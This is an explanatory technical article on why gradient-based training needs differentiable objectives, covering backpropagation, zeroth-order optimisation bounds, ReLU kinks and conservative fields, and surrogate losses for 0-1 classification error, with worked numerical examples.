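# Why training by gradient descent needs differentiable objectives, and what happens when outcomes have no gradient

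## What a gradient is and why it makes training cheap

Machine learning builds a program by adjusting numbers until the program behaves well, instead of writing the behaviour down as rules. These numbers are the model's parameters, or weights. A toy model may have two, and a large language model has billions. To compare settings of these parameters, training needs a single number that scores the model, called the objective. The objective is called a loss if training tries to lower it and a reward if training tries to raise it. Raising a reward is the same as lowering its negative, so textbooks mostly treat losses.

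Nearly all current models learn by gradient descent or some refinement of it. With one parameter, the loss is a curve, and its slope at a point is how fast the loss rises or falls as the parameter increases. With many parameters, each has its own slope, which is how fast the loss changes when only that parameter moves. The list of all these slopes is the gradient. Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of each parameter's slope from that parameter, computes the new slopes, and repeats. The multiplier is called the step size, written η.

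Suppose a model predicts a number from an input x by the formula wx + b, with parameters w = 3 and b = −4. One training example has x = 2 and the right answer 5. The model predicts 2, so the error is 3 and the loss, which is the squared error, is 9. The slope of the loss is −12 for w and −6 for b. Both slopes are negative, so gradient descent increases both parameters. With a learning rate of η = 0.01, w becomes 3.12 and b becomes −3.94. The prediction rises to 2.30 and the loss falls to 7.29.

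### The descent guarantee

A slope describes the function at one point, and a step leaves that point. Whether the step helps depends on how fast the slope changes along the way. Write θ for all the parameters together, f for the loss, g for the gradient at θ, and ‖g‖² for the sum of the squared slopes. Then

f(θ − ηg) ≤ f(θ) − η(1 − Lη/2)‖g‖².

When θ moves a distance r, the gradient changes by at most L times r, and a function with such a limit L is called smooth. Nesterov (2011), in *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions*, gives an equivalent definition of L, under which the function's true value at a new point differs from the straight-line forecast, made with the gradient at the old point, by at most L/2 times the squared distance between the points. A gradient step covers the distance η‖g‖, so the forecast falls by η‖g‖² and is off by at most Lη²‖g‖²/2. The true value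 therefore falls by at least the difference, which is the guarantee.

In the toy model L is 10 and ‖g‖² is 144 + 36 = 180. With η = 0.01 the right-hand side is 9 − 0.01 × 0.95 × 180 = 7.29, which is exactly the loss after the step. A step size of 0.1, which is 1/L, reduces the loss to zero. At 0.2 the parameters overshoot and the loss is 9 again, and at 0.3 it rises to 36. In general, any η below 2/L lowers the loss unless the gradient is already zero, and η = 1/L gives the best bound, a drop of at least ‖g‖²/(2L).

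This condition is stronger than differentiability, which only requires a well-defined slope at each point. The function θ⁴ has a slope everywhere, but no single L bounds how fast that slope changes, because the rate keeps growing away from zero. From θ = 3 with η = 0.1, one step lands on −7.8, and the loss rises from 81 to about 3,700. The absolute value |θ| fails the condition only at zero, where its slope jumps from −1 to 1. Starting from 0.05 with η = 0.1, gradient descent alternates between −0.05 and 0.05 and never gets closer to the minimum. A function made of flat stretches has slope zero almost everywhere. On those stretches the guarantee holds but is useless, because the step has length zero.

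The guarantee also limits the number of steps needed. Let Δ be the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss. As long as ‖g‖ is above some small tolerance ε, each step with η = 1/L lowers the loss by more than ε²/(2L). The total decrease cannot exceed Δ, so gradient descent reaches a point where the loss is nearly level after at most 2LΔ/ε² steps. That point may not be the global minimum, which is intractable to find for arbitrary functions in general. A larger model may have a larger L or Δ, but the number of parameters, usually written d, does not otherwise affect this limit.

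So gradient descent is cheap if the gradient is cheap.

### Backpropagation on three steps of arithmetic

The toy model computes its loss in three steps:

1. a = w × x = 3 × 2 = 6
2. s = a + b = 6 − 4 = 2
3. loss = (s − 5)² = 9

Backpropagation runs through these steps in reverse and computes the slope of the final loss with respect to each step's inputs. Step 3 is a square, whose slope with respect to s is 2 × (s − 5) = −6. Step 2 is a sum, so a small change in a or b changes s by the same amount, and the slope of the loss is −6 for both. The slope for b needs no further steps. Step 1 multiplies w by 2, so a change in w changes a by twice as much, and the slope for w is −6 × 2 = −12.

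The backward pass uses the chain rule of calculus, multiplying the slopes along a chain of steps. Where one number feeds several later steps, it adds up the contributions. It visits each step only once and reuses the results, as it did with the −6, which it computed once and used for both parameters. Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, shows that writing out each slope separately means summing over every path from a parameter to the loss, and the effort typically grows exponentially with the depth of the computation.

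A neural network is trained on a single loss, computed through a long sequence of multiplications, additions and simple functions. Automatic differentiation software applies the chain rule to each step of such a computation. *Automatic Differentiation* (2015) points out that the reverse mode of this method is essentially backpropagation. Several people discovered it independently. Griewank traces it to chemical engineering and circuit design in the 1960s and to Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student who thought of it in 1970 as a way to estimate rounding errors. Neural-network research made it widely known in 1986.

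### All the slopes for the price of a few evaluations

Reverse mode takes at most a small, fixed multiple of the operations needed to compute the function itself, however many parameters there are. Baur and Strassen (1983) proved in *The Complexity of Partial Derivatives* that if a program computes a function using additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions, another program can compute the function and all its slopes in at most four times as many operations. The factor is three if only multiplications and divisions between non-constant quantities count.

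Each operation in the forward pass adds a small, fixed amount of work to the backward pass, however many parameters there are. For example, if the forward pass computes a × b, the backward pass takes the slope of the loss with respect to the product and multiplies it by b to get the contribution for a, and by a to get the contribution for b. That makes three multiplications instead of one, plus an addition to collect the results. Baur and Strassen wanted to show that certain algebraic functions are hard to compute, and were not concerned with training. Because computing all of a function's slopes takes only a small multiple of the work of computing the function, they could carry over known lower bounds from the slopes to the function.

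Later texts, such as Kakade's course notes, often give the factor as five. This is partly because neural networks also use exponentials, logarithms and functions with kinks, which Baur and Strassen's theorem doesn't cover. Bolte, Boustany and colleagues (2022), in *On the Complexity of Nonsmooth Automatic Differentiation*, proved a factor of five for programs that include these, counting every operation equally. In practice the ratio can be lower. Griewank quotes the optimisation researcher Phil Wolfe, who said in 1982 that it was usually 1.5. The toy model's ratio is also 1.5, since it takes four operations forward (multiply, add, subtract, square) and two more multiplications for the slopes.

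The backward pass takes little computation when the objective is a single number. For a function with m outputs, the computation grows in proportion to m, and Griewank gives a simple example where no method could avoid this. This is one reason training combines everything into one score. The backward pass also needs the intermediate values of the forward pass in reverse order, so the plain version stores a record of every operation. To save memory, programmers can store only some of the values and recompute the rest, a technique known as checkpointing. Griewank notes that a good schedule keeps the growth in both memory and time logarithmic.

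The obvious alternative is finite differences, which means nudging each parameter in turn and measuring the change in the loss. Raising w from 3 to 3.01 lowers the toy loss from 9 to 8.8804, which gives an estimated slope of −11.96, while the true slope is −12. A smaller nudge reduces that error until the computer's rounding error outweighs the improvement. The bigger problem is that finite differences need d + 1 evaluations of the loss, one at the starting point and one for each of the d parameters. For a model with a billion parameters, that is 1,000,000,001 evaluations for one gradient. If an evaluation took a tenth of a second, one step of gradient descent would take about three years, compared with about half a second using backpropagation.

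### Training from values alone

Methods that use only values of the objective and never its slopes go by the name of zeroth-order methods. They need not nudge parameters one at a time. A cleverer scheme moves all of them at once in a random direction z, measures how much the loss changes, and uses the change to scale z:

ĝ = [f(θ + μz) − f(θ)]/μ × z,

where μ is a small number and each entry of z is an independent random draw with mean 0 and variance 1. If the loss went up, ĝ points along z, and the step goes the other way. Averaged over many draws of z, ĝ equals the true gradient, apart from a small error that shrinks with μ. This costs two evaluations, whatever the size of the model.

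A gradient estimate made from random directions has a small bias (how far off it is on average) but an enormous variance (how much it varies from sample to sample), because a random direction in a space of a billion dimensions is almost always nearly perpendicular to the gradient. *An Educated Guess* (Hübotter, Thill and colleagues, 2026) gives the expected squared error of an estimate averaged over n random directions drawn from a normal distribution as (d + 1)/n times ‖g‖², where d is the number of parameters and g is the gradient. With a billion parameters and a thousand directions, the expected squared error is about a million times the squared length of the gradient.

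Descent still works with noise of that size, but only with tiny steps. When ĝ replaces g in the descent guarantee and we average over the random direction, the helpful term is still η‖g‖², because ĝ equals g on average. The harmful term becomes Lη²/2 times the average of ‖ĝ‖², which Nesterov proved is at most (d + 4)‖g‖² when μ is vanishingly small. The best step size under this bound is 1/(L(d + 4)), and the guaranteed drop in loss per step is d + 4 times smaller than with the true gradient. Finite differences need d + 1 evaluations per step, while random directions need two evaluations per step but roughly d times as many steps, so the total number of evaluations is about the same.

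Nesterov turned this into a theorem, which he later published with Vladimir Spokoiny. For smooth convex functions (bowl-shaped ones, where every local minimum is a global minimum), random search needs at most about d times as many steps as gradient descent. For convex functions with kinks, the factor is d if the method can measure the slope along z exactly, and d² in his analysis if it has to estimate the slope from differences in function values.

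Training usually adds a further source of noise, because each step uses a random sample of the data. Duchi, Jordan and colleagues studied this case in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (2013). They assumed a convex objective, a bounded region of parameters and gradients of bounded average size, and their method could evaluate two parameter settings on the same random sample. After k steps, the gap between its loss and the best loss is proportional to √d/√k, compared with 1/√k for a gradient method. It therefore needs d times as many steps to reach a given accuracy ε, or about d/ε². They also proved that no method using pairs of values can do better by more than a constant, or in some cases logarithmic, factor. The pairing matters a great deal because the sample's noise cancels when one value is subtracted from the other. With only one value per sample, the noise no longer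 cancels, and one elaborate method of this kind had an error bound proportional to d¹⁶/√k.

These results left open whether noise was the reason that methods without gradients need so many evaluations. An exact function value may depend on every parameter, so a clever enough method might get more information from it than random search does. Three results from 2026 largely rule this out. *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds for Randomized Algorithms in Exact Value Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers convex functions of bounded steepness with noiseless values. It shows that any method that uses only these values, including random and adaptive ones, needs about d/ε² evaluations for moderate accuracy and about d² for high accuracy, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of parameters and ε is the allowed error. With gradients, moderate accuracy takes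 about 1/ε² evaluations.

The training losses of neural networks are not convex. For smooth nonconvex functions in general, Xia and Yuan (2026) proved in *On Global Joint Lower Bounds in Zeroth-Order Nonconvex Optimization* that finding a point where the gradient is shorter than ε takes on the order of d/ε² exact evaluations, or d/ε⁴ when each evaluation uses a random sample. This holds when d is large enough compared with the accuracy. Because d multiplies the whole count, a method cannot in general use about d evaluations to learn the useful directions once and then reuse them for the rest of training.

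These are worst cases, and fewer evaluations can be enough if the loss curves sharply in only a few directions, because a random step then does little harm in the others. Peng, Tang and Jia (2026), in *Lower Bounds for Smooth Nonconvex Zeroth-Order Optimization*, measured this with a number E between 1 and d, which limits the total upward curvature to E times L. The random-direction method then needs on the order of E × LΔ/ε² evaluations if it keeps only the steps that lower the loss, so E takes the place of d. Low total curvature is a common explanation for why random search can adjust large language models at all. However, Peng and colleagues proved that methods without randomness can lose most or all of this reduction, because for any search order fixed in advance, there can be a function whose useful directions the search misses.

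### Five ways to lose a useful gradient

A gradient is useful when it exists, when it describes how the objective changes over the length of a step, and when software can compute it by the chain rule. Many objectives fail one of these conditions. A kink, such as the corner of |θ| at zero, leaves the slope undefined at a point and makes it jump from one side to the other. A step function, such as a count of correct answers, has slope zero almost everywhere, so the gradient exists there but carries no information. A discrete random choice, such as a language model drawing its next word, breaks the chain because a small change in the parameters can't produce a slightly different word. An outside program may return only a score. Nesterov had in mind old engineering software that was too costly to modify, but a test suite or a person's verdict has the same effect. Finally, a long or unstable chain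 of steps can make a gradient useless even when software computes it correctly. Slopes along a chain multiply, so a hundred steps that each stretch a small change by a tenth turn a slope of 1 into nearly 14,000, and a hundred steps that each shrink it by a tenth leave about 0.00003.

### How averaging restores a slope

Randomness causes one of these losses of gradient, but it can also repair some of them. Suppose a single draw succeeds with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which rises from 0 to 1 as θ grows, and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The computer picks a random number u between 0 and 1 and declares success if u is below p. If u is 0.3, the reward stays at 0 as θ rises until p passes 0.3, near θ = −0.85, and is 1 from there on. The slope is zero on both sides of the jump, and the same is true for any other value of u.

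The average reward over all values of u is p, a curve without jumps. Its slope is p(1 − p) at every θ, although no single outcome has a slope. At θ = 0, where p is one half, the slope is 0.25, so gradient ascent can raise the average reward by increasing θ.

The slope can be very small. At p = 0.001, where θ is about −6.9, the slope is also about 0.001, so training barely changes a model that almost always fails. Sampling makes this worse. In this toy case the slope is exactly p(1 − p), but a language model has too many possible answers to sum over, so training has to estimate the slope from the outcomes of sampled attempts, using the score-function estimator. With p = 0.001, there is a 37 per cent chance that a thousand attempts include no success, in which case every attempt earns the same reward.

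The same trick works when the objective involves no chance, because training can add randomness. Smoothing replaces f(θ) with the average of f(θ + μz), where z is drawn at random from a standard normal distribution. Nesterov showed that the smoothed function has a gradient for any positive μ. For example, a reward that jumps from 0 to 1 at θ = 0 becomes an S-shaped curve. With μ = 1, its slope is 0.40 at the jump and about 0.0001 four units away. At a fixed μ, the average of the random-direction estimate ĝ is exactly the gradient of the smoothed function, so the estimate works even where f has no gradient. Evolution strategies use this fact to update a model from the scores of many randomly altered copies.

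Training on the smoothed function improves a slightly different objective from f, so where f has a gradient, the estimate of it is biased. Ma and Huang (2025), in *On the Optimal Construction of Unbiased Gradient Estimators for Zeroth-Order Optimization*, removed the bias by combining differences at randomly chosen, ever smaller values of μ. With well-chosen settings, they kept the variance at its usual order, about d times ‖g‖². Their construction needs a smooth f, so it doesn't work for a step function. For functions with kinks, Nesterov bounded the effects of smoothing. If f is never steeper than K, smoothing changes its value by at most μK√d, and the smoothed function has an L of at most 2K√d/μ. Keeping the change below ε therefore means taking μ = ε/(K√d), which makes the bound on L 2dK²/ε. A smaller μ keeps the objective closer to the original but makes it more sharply curved. The number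 of steps also now depends on the number of parameters through L, which it doesn't for plain gradient descent.

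## ReLU networks: objectives with kinks

A kink is the mildest way to lose a gradient, because the slope is missing only at the kink itself and exists on both sides of it. The best-known source of kinks in neural networks is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

ReLU(x) = max(x, 0).

ReLU's slope is 0 for negative x and 1 for positive x. The two halves meet in a corner at x = 0, so the slope is undefined there. Each neuron in a ReLU network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a parameter called the bias, and applies ReLU to the result.

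The toy model of the previous section becomes such a neuron if its prediction is ReLU(wx + b). With w = 3, b = −4 and x = 2, the sum is 2, ReLU leaves it unchanged, and the slopes of the loss are still −12 and −6. With b = −7, the sum is −1, the prediction is 0, and both slopes are zero. Gradient descent on this example therefore doesn't change w or b, although other examples may still activate the neuron. With b = −6, the sum is 0. Raising b slightly lowers the loss at a rate of 10, while lowering b doesn't change the loss.

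The kink lies wherever 2w + b = 0, which is a line in the plane of all possible pairs (w, b). A line has no area, so a point picked at random has probability zero of lying on it. More generally, by Rademacher's theorem, a function whose steepness is bounded around every point has a gradient everywhere except on a set of measure zero, meaning a set without volume. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) gives this as the practical reason why ReLU networks train. After a random start, a neuron's sum practically never equals zero. If it does, software still has to return a value, and common training libraries such as PyTorch and TensorFlow return 0. This value is usually written ReLU'(0), although it is a convention and not a slope.

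### Kinks that cancel

The convention can produce a wrong slope even where the function has no kink. In *Provably Correct Automatic Subdifferentiation for Qualified Programs*, Kakade and Lee (2019) wrote the function x as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). At x = 3 this is 3 − 0, and at x = −3 it is 0 − 3. The true slope is 1 everywhere, but setting ReLU's slope at 0 to 0 gives a slope of 0 at x = 0.

Let c be the value the software uses for ReLU'(0). At x = 0 the chain rule gives c for the first term and c for the second, where two minus signs cancel. The software therefore returns 2c, which is 0 under the usual convention c = 0.

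Setting c to 1/2 gives the correct slope for this program. But ReLU(ReLU(x)) − ReLU(−x) also equals x, and here the chain rule gives c² + c, or 0.75. Getting the correct slope of 1 requires c = (√5 − 1)/2, about 0.618, which gives the wrong slope for the original program. So no single value of c works for all programs. The table gives the computed slope at x = 0 for three programs that all compute x.

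| Program | c = 0 | c = 1/2 | c ≈ 0.618 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) | 0 | 1 | 1.24 |
| ReLU(ReLU(x)) − ReLU(−x) | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 10x − 9(ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)) | 10 | 1 | −1.12 |

Kakade and Lee were not sure this error could be ignored, even though it occurs at a single point. They compared it to numerical linear algebra, where exactly degenerate systems of equations almost never occur, but researchers learned from numerical problems to handle them with care.

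### Subgradients and conservative fields

Mathematicians have long used subgradients in place of gradients at kinks. A subgradient of a convex function at a point is the slope of a line that touches the graph there and never rises above it. At x = 0, every number from 0 to 1 is a subgradient of ReLU. Where a convex function is smooth, its only subgradient is the ordinary slope.

Functions that are not convex may have no such line. The graph of −ReLU(x) has a corner pointing upwards, and every line through that corner rises above the graph on at least one side. This function is about the simplest possible ReLU network, yet Bareilles, Gehret and colleagues point out in *Deep Learning as the Disciplined Construction of Tame Objects* (2025) that it violates convexity and all the weaker assumptions that usually replace it in optimisation theory.

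The standard remedy is the Clarke subgradient. The Clarke subgradients at a kink are the limits of gradients at smooth points approaching the kink, together with all weighted averages of those limits. For −ReLU at 0, they are all the numbers from −1 to 0. For the function x, the only Clarke subgradient is 1, however one writes the program. The 0 that software returns for ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) at x = 0 is therefore not a Clarke subgradient. Backpropagation relies on the chain rule, which does not hold in general for Clarke subgradients.

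Bolte and Pauwels (2019), in *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient methods and deep learning*, therefore looked for a weaker notion that still obeys the chain rule. They started from the fact that adding up a function's slope along a path gives the function's total change. A conservative field assigns a set of vectors to each point so that, along every path, the function's rate of change at almost every moment equals the dot product of the path's velocity with any vector in the set at the current point.

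For the function x, suppose the field assigns the set {1} to every point except 0, and {0, 1} to 0. A path that crosses 0 is there only for an instant, so using the wrong slope, 0, at that point doesn't affect the total change. A path that rests at 0 has velocity 0, so both slopes give the correct rate of change, which is 0. The field therefore passes the test.

Bolte and Pauwels proved that a conservative field equals the ordinary gradient except on a set of measure zero, and that conservative fields obey the chain rule. Automatic differentiation therefore always returns an element of a conservative field for the kinds of function that make up neural networks. They used these results to prove that the loss converges under stochastic gradient descent (gradient descent on random samples of the data) as implemented in software.

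The weaker notion can produce false stopping points. Gradient descent stops where the slope is zero, and the set {0, 1} contains zero, so 0 counts as a stopping point of the function x even though the function keeps decreasing to the left. Under the usual convention, a run that starts exactly at 0 never moves.

Later work has dealt with this gap and widened the class of functions. Bareilles and colleagues set out the convergence theory for "tame" functions, which cannot, for example, have infinitely many wiggles in a bounded interval. Combining tame functions in the usual ways yields another tame function, and the class includes nearly all the activation functions and losses in use. Traoré (2026), in *Piecewise smooth functions and conservative fields*, instead required only that the function be continuous and consist of finitely many smooth pieces, and constructed such a function outside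 the usual tame setting. Stochastic training with the slope of the current piece then converges to points where some conservative field contains zero, provided the parameters stay bounded and the step size shrinks towards zero. With a further condition on the boundaries between pieces, which ReLU networks meet, almost every starting point and step-size scale leads to points where zero is a Clarke subgradient. This rules out false stops like the one at x = 0, but it does not establish how long training takes.

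### Cheap slopes and hard questions

Bolte and colleagues proved that computing a member of a conservative field for a ReLU program takes at most five times as much computation as evaluating the program. Finding a true Clarke subgradient is harder. Kakade and Lee gave a randomised method that takes at most six times as much computation as evaluating the function. It picks a random direction and uses the branch that each ReLU would take after a tiny step in that direction. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) at x = 0, a step to the right switches on the first ReLU and a step to the left switches on the second, and the slope is 1 either way.

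The method requires a condition on how the library's functions branch. A ReLU that tests whether x ≥ 0 meets the condition, but one that tests whether x³ ≥ 0 does not, because x³ has slope zero at the boundary. Bolte and colleagues consider the condition very strong, and they conjecture that no method using as little computation exists for all programs.

They also proved that deciding whether a ReLU program fails to be differentiable at a given point is NP-hard, so nobody knows a fast general method for it. This is true even if the program uses only addition, subtraction, ReLU and the numbers −1, 0 and 1. The difficulty is plausible because n ReLUs that all sit at their kinks have up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns nearby, and the kinks may or may not cancel.

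Ordinary networks often avoid the problem. Lee, Park and Aiken (2023) proved in *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters* that when every neuron has its own bias, automatic differentiation returns the true gradient wherever one exists and a Clarke subgradient everywhere else. They also found a simple test for differentiability.

This holds because separate biases prevent kinks from cancelling. With biases, the earlier program becomes ReLU(x + b₁) − ReLU(−x + b₂), whose kinks move independently as b₁ and b₂ change. When all three parameters are 0, this function has a kink, and the usual convention returns slope 0 for each parameter. That is the true gradient at nearby points where both biases are slightly negative and both ReLUs are off. *Computation of Generalized Derivatives for Abs-Smooth Functions by Backward Mode Algorithmic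 Differentiation* (2024) extends the result to the average loss over a batch of examples, provided that the software uses the same convention for every example. Convolutional layers usually don't meet the separate-bias condition because they share one bias among many outputs.

### How often training lands on a kink

The measure-zero argument applies to the real numbers, but a computer can represent only finitely many of them. This finite set has measure zero, so in principle automatic differentiation could return the wrong slope at every number in it. Lee and colleagues built a program that computes x plus a constant, but for which automatic differentiation returns an arbitrary slope at every such number.

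For networks with biases, they showed that the share of representable parameter settings at which the network has a kink for a given input is at most the total number of kinks in its activation functions divided by the number of representable values. For a million ReLUs in 32-bit arithmetic, which has about 4.3 billion values, that share is at most 0.023 per cent. In 16-bit arithmetic, with 65,536 values, the bound exceeds 100 per cent and so is uninformative.

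Experiments show the same dependence on precision. Bertoin, Bolte and colleagues (2021), in *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation*, ran backpropagation on image classifiers with ReLU'(0) = 0 and again with ReLU'(0) = 1. The results differed for every random setting of the weights at 16 bits, for 40 per cent at 32 bits and for none at 64 bits. They first reported that the choice significantly affected training, with 0 working best for plain stochastic gradient descent, but in a 2023 erratum they reported a much smaller effect on learning.

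Boustany (2024), in *On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff*, ran a similar test on max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch of an image. Max pooling has a kink wherever two values tie for the largest, which happens often in patches of uniform colour. The usual convention gives the whole slope to the first of the tied values, and an alternative shares it equally. For VGG11, a convolutional network, on the CIFAR-10 image set, the two rules' results differed by more than rounding noise on all batches at 16-bit precision, 47 per cent of batches at 32-bit and none at 64-bit.

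These differences barely affected training. Boustany multiplied the gap between the two rules by a factor β, where 0 is the usual rule and 1 is equal sharing. At 32 bits, networks trained for 200 epochs (passes through the data) from the same starting point reached similar accuracy for every β up to 1,000 and lower accuracy only at 10,000. At 16 bits, training was stable up to 100 and broke down above 1,000.

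With four tied values and β = 10,000, the first value gets a slope of −7,499 and each of the others gets 2,500. The four slopes add up to 1, so they belong to a conservative field, but updates of that size ruin training. No sensible library would use this rule, and Boustany saw no effect on loss or accuracy at realistic values of β.

The value chosen for ReLU'(0) can still decide what happens to a neuron that starts exactly on its kink. *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization* (2023) describes a single neuron whose sum is 0 and whose target is −1. If ReLU'(0) is set to 0, the neuron doesn't move. If it is set to any positive value, a training step pushes the sum below zero, where the slope is zero and the neuron is stuck. When training is idealised as infinitely small steps, a positive value leaves the equations with no solution, because the neuron can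 neither stay on the kink nor leave it.

### What kinks cost

When the loss has kinks, gradient descent loses its descent guarantee, and a subgradient step may raise the loss however short the step is. Take the loss |u| + 2|v| at u = 1, v = 0, with |v| written in code as 2 ReLU(v) − v. Under the usual convention that ReLU has slope 0 at 0, the software returns slope 1 for u and −2 for v, which is a valid subgradient. A step of size η = 0.1 gives u = 0.9 and v = 0.2, and the loss rises from 1 to 1.3. For any η up to 1, it rises by 3η.

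The step does bring the parameters closer to the minimum at (0, 0), from a distance of 1 to about 0.92. Convergence proofs for convex functions use this distance in place of the loss. Let g be the subgradient, θ* the minimum, and "gap" the current loss minus the lowest loss. The squared distance after a step is

‖θ − ηg − θ*‖² = ‖θ − θ*‖² − 2η g·(θ − θ*) + η²‖g‖²,

where the dot means multiplying entry by entry and summing. The subgradient's line never rises above the graph, so g·(θ − θ*) is at least the gap. If the loss is never steeper than K, the squared distance changes by at most −2η × gap + η²K². Adding this up over k steps from a starting distance R shows that the average gap is at most R²/(2ηk) + ηK²/2.

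With a fixed step size, the second term stays the same however many steps are taken. For |θ| with η = 0.1 it is 0.05, the value at which gradient descent got stuck in the previous section. The best step size, η = R/(K√k), gives a gap of at most KR/√k for the best point visited. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of Nesterov's work, gives the bound 2LR²/(k + 4) for gradient descent with η = 1/L on smooth convex functions. If K, L and R are all 1, these bounds guarantee a gap of 0.01 after 196 steps on a smooth function and 10,000 on one with kinks. For a gap of 0.001, the figures are 1,996 steps on a smooth function and a million on one with kinks.

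The slower rate is a worst case for methods that use only values and subgradients. Gasnikov and colleagues describe how Nesterov overcame such limits by using the function's formula, for example to replace the function with a smooth approximation. In a neural network, averaging the loss over the data also makes the kinks smaller. When a neuron's sum crosses zero for one example in a thousand, the slope of the average loss jumps by only a thousandth as much as the slope of that example's loss.

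## Classifiers judged by accuracy: an objective that is flat almost everywhere

A classifier sorts inputs into classes, such as emails into spam and genuine mail. People usually judge it by its accuracy, the share of inputs it gets right. The corresponding loss for one example is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Its average over the data is the error rate.

A model with one parameter w computes the probability that an input x has label 1 as p = 1/(1 + e^(−wx)), and it answers 1 when p is above one half. Its training data are eleven points with label 1, ten at x = 1 and one at x = −20. The model makes one error for every positive w, at x = −20, and ten errors for every negative w, at x = 1.

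The error count has slope zero everywhere except at w = 0, where it jumps and has no slope. Gradient descent that starts at w = −3 computes a slope of zero, so it stays there, with ten errors.

ReLU networks also have objectives that are differentiable almost everywhere, and they train well. Unlike the error count, their objectives are continuous, so the slopes along a path add up to the total change. The error count falls from 10 to 1 between w = −3 and w = 3, but its slopes add up to 0 because the whole change happens in the jump. More data adds a jump wherever an example's score crosses the line between the classes, but the function stays flat between jumps.

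### Searching for the fewest errors

Training could instead search directly for the parameters with the fewest errors, without using slopes. For the eleven points, this takes two checks, one on each side of zero. The search is much harder for a linear classifier with many features. Such a classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and an offset, and answers according to the sign of the total. If some linear classifier gets every training example right, fast algorithms can find one. If none does, finding one with the fewest errors is NP-hard in general.

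Finding even roughly the best linear classifier is still hard. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks* (2014) cites a 2009 theorem by Guruswami and Raghavendra, which shows that it is NP-hard to distinguish data sets on which some linear classifier is almost perfect from those on which no linear classifier does much better than a coin toss.

Exact methods exist for small problems. Xi He's algorithm in *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem* (2023) takes on the order of N^(D+1) steps for N examples with D features, which is 100 million steps for 100 examples with three features and 10³³ for 1,000 examples with ten. On small real data sets, it found a classifier with the fewest possible training errors, and on most data sets it also had higher test accuracy than the methods He compared it with. *Robust binary classification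 with the 01 loss* (2020) reports that earlier approximate searches, which are faster, did worse than standard training on real test data.

### Surrogate losses and calibration

Standard training minimises a surrogate loss, a continuous objective with useful slopes that replaces the error count. (A reward model that predicts human judgements is also a surrogate, but a learned one.) Suppose the labels are 1 and −1 and the model gives each input a score, which is wx in the example. The margin m is the score times the label, so it is positive when the answer is right. The 0-1 loss is a step function of m. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), falls in a straight line until m reaches 1. Cross-entropy is log(1 + e^(−m)), the negative log of the probability the model gives to the correct label. This second definition also works for more than two classes. The hinge loss and cross-entropy are both convex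 in m, so gradient methods can find the global minimum for a linear model.

Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, worked out when minimising a surrogate also minimises the error rate. An input x may have label 1 with probability η and −1 otherwise, for example because the same symptoms can come from two diseases. The prediction with the fewest errors on x is 1 if η is above one half and −1 if it is below. A surrogate is classification-calibrated if, for every η other than one half, scores with the wrong sign have a strictly higher average loss than the best score.

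A convex loss is calibrated exactly when it has a slope at m = 0 and that slope is negative. The hinge loss meets this condition, because its kink is at m = 1. Bartlett and colleagues also give a convex loss that does not, e^(−2m) for negative m and e^(−m) for positive m, which has a kink at zero. If η is 0.4, the right answer is −1, but the average loss is lowest at a score of 0, which favours neither class.

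They also showed how a small excess in the surrogate limits the excess in the error rate, where "excess" means the amount above the lowest value that any function could reach. If η is 0.7, answering −1 raises the error rate at this input from 0.3 to 0.7, an excess of 0.4. The lowest average hinge loss is 0.6, at a score of 1, and any score of 0 or below gives at least 1, so the excess hinge loss is also at least 0.4. The same bound holds at every η, so the excess error averaged over all inputs is never larger than the average excess hinge loss.

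Cross-entropy gives a weaker limit on the excess error. If η is 0.55, the wrong answer adds 0.1 to the error rate but may add only 0.005 to the cross-entropy. The table applies the general bound to an excess loss of 0.01.

| Surrogate | Loss at margin m | Largest possible excess error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − m) | 0.01 |
| Squared hinge | max(0, 1 − m)² | 0.10 |
| Cross-entropy | log(1 + e^(−m)) | 0.14 |
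| Exponential | e^(−m) | 0.14 |

Calibration does not guarantee fast training. Osokin, Bach and Lacoste-Julien (2017), in *On Structured Prediction Theory with Calibrated Convex Surrogate Losses*, studied tasks where the answer is a whole sequence or image, so the number of possible answers grows exponentially with the answer's size. If only a completely correct answer counts, training may have to minimise the surrogate to an exponentially small error before the 0-1 loss improves. The problem becomes tractable if the loss gives credit for partly correct answers and the model's scores obey matching constraints. In some cases an uncalibrated surrogate reaches a limited accuracy exponentially faster than a calibrated one.

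### A calibrated loss that makes ten errors

On the eleven points, the total cross-entropy is

10 log(1 + e^(−w)) + log(1 + e^(20w)).

At w = 0, each of the ten points contributes −0.5 to the slope and the distant point contributes +10. The total slope is 5, so gradient descent makes w negative. It settles near w = −0.053, where the loss is 7.50, compared with 7.62 at w = 0 and 23.13 at w = 1. Any negative w gives ten errors, including w = −0.05, where the hinge loss has its minimum.

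The distant point outweighs the others because a small change in w moves its score 20 times as far as theirs. If it were at x = −9, it would contribute only 4.5 to the slope, making the total −0.5, and minimising cross-entropy would leave one error.

This result is consistent with both losses being calibrated, because Bartlett and colleagues assumed that the model can be any function, so its score at each input can be set independently. In the model here, the score at x = −20 is always −20 times the score at x = 1. A more flexible model could give both inputs a positive score and make no errors.

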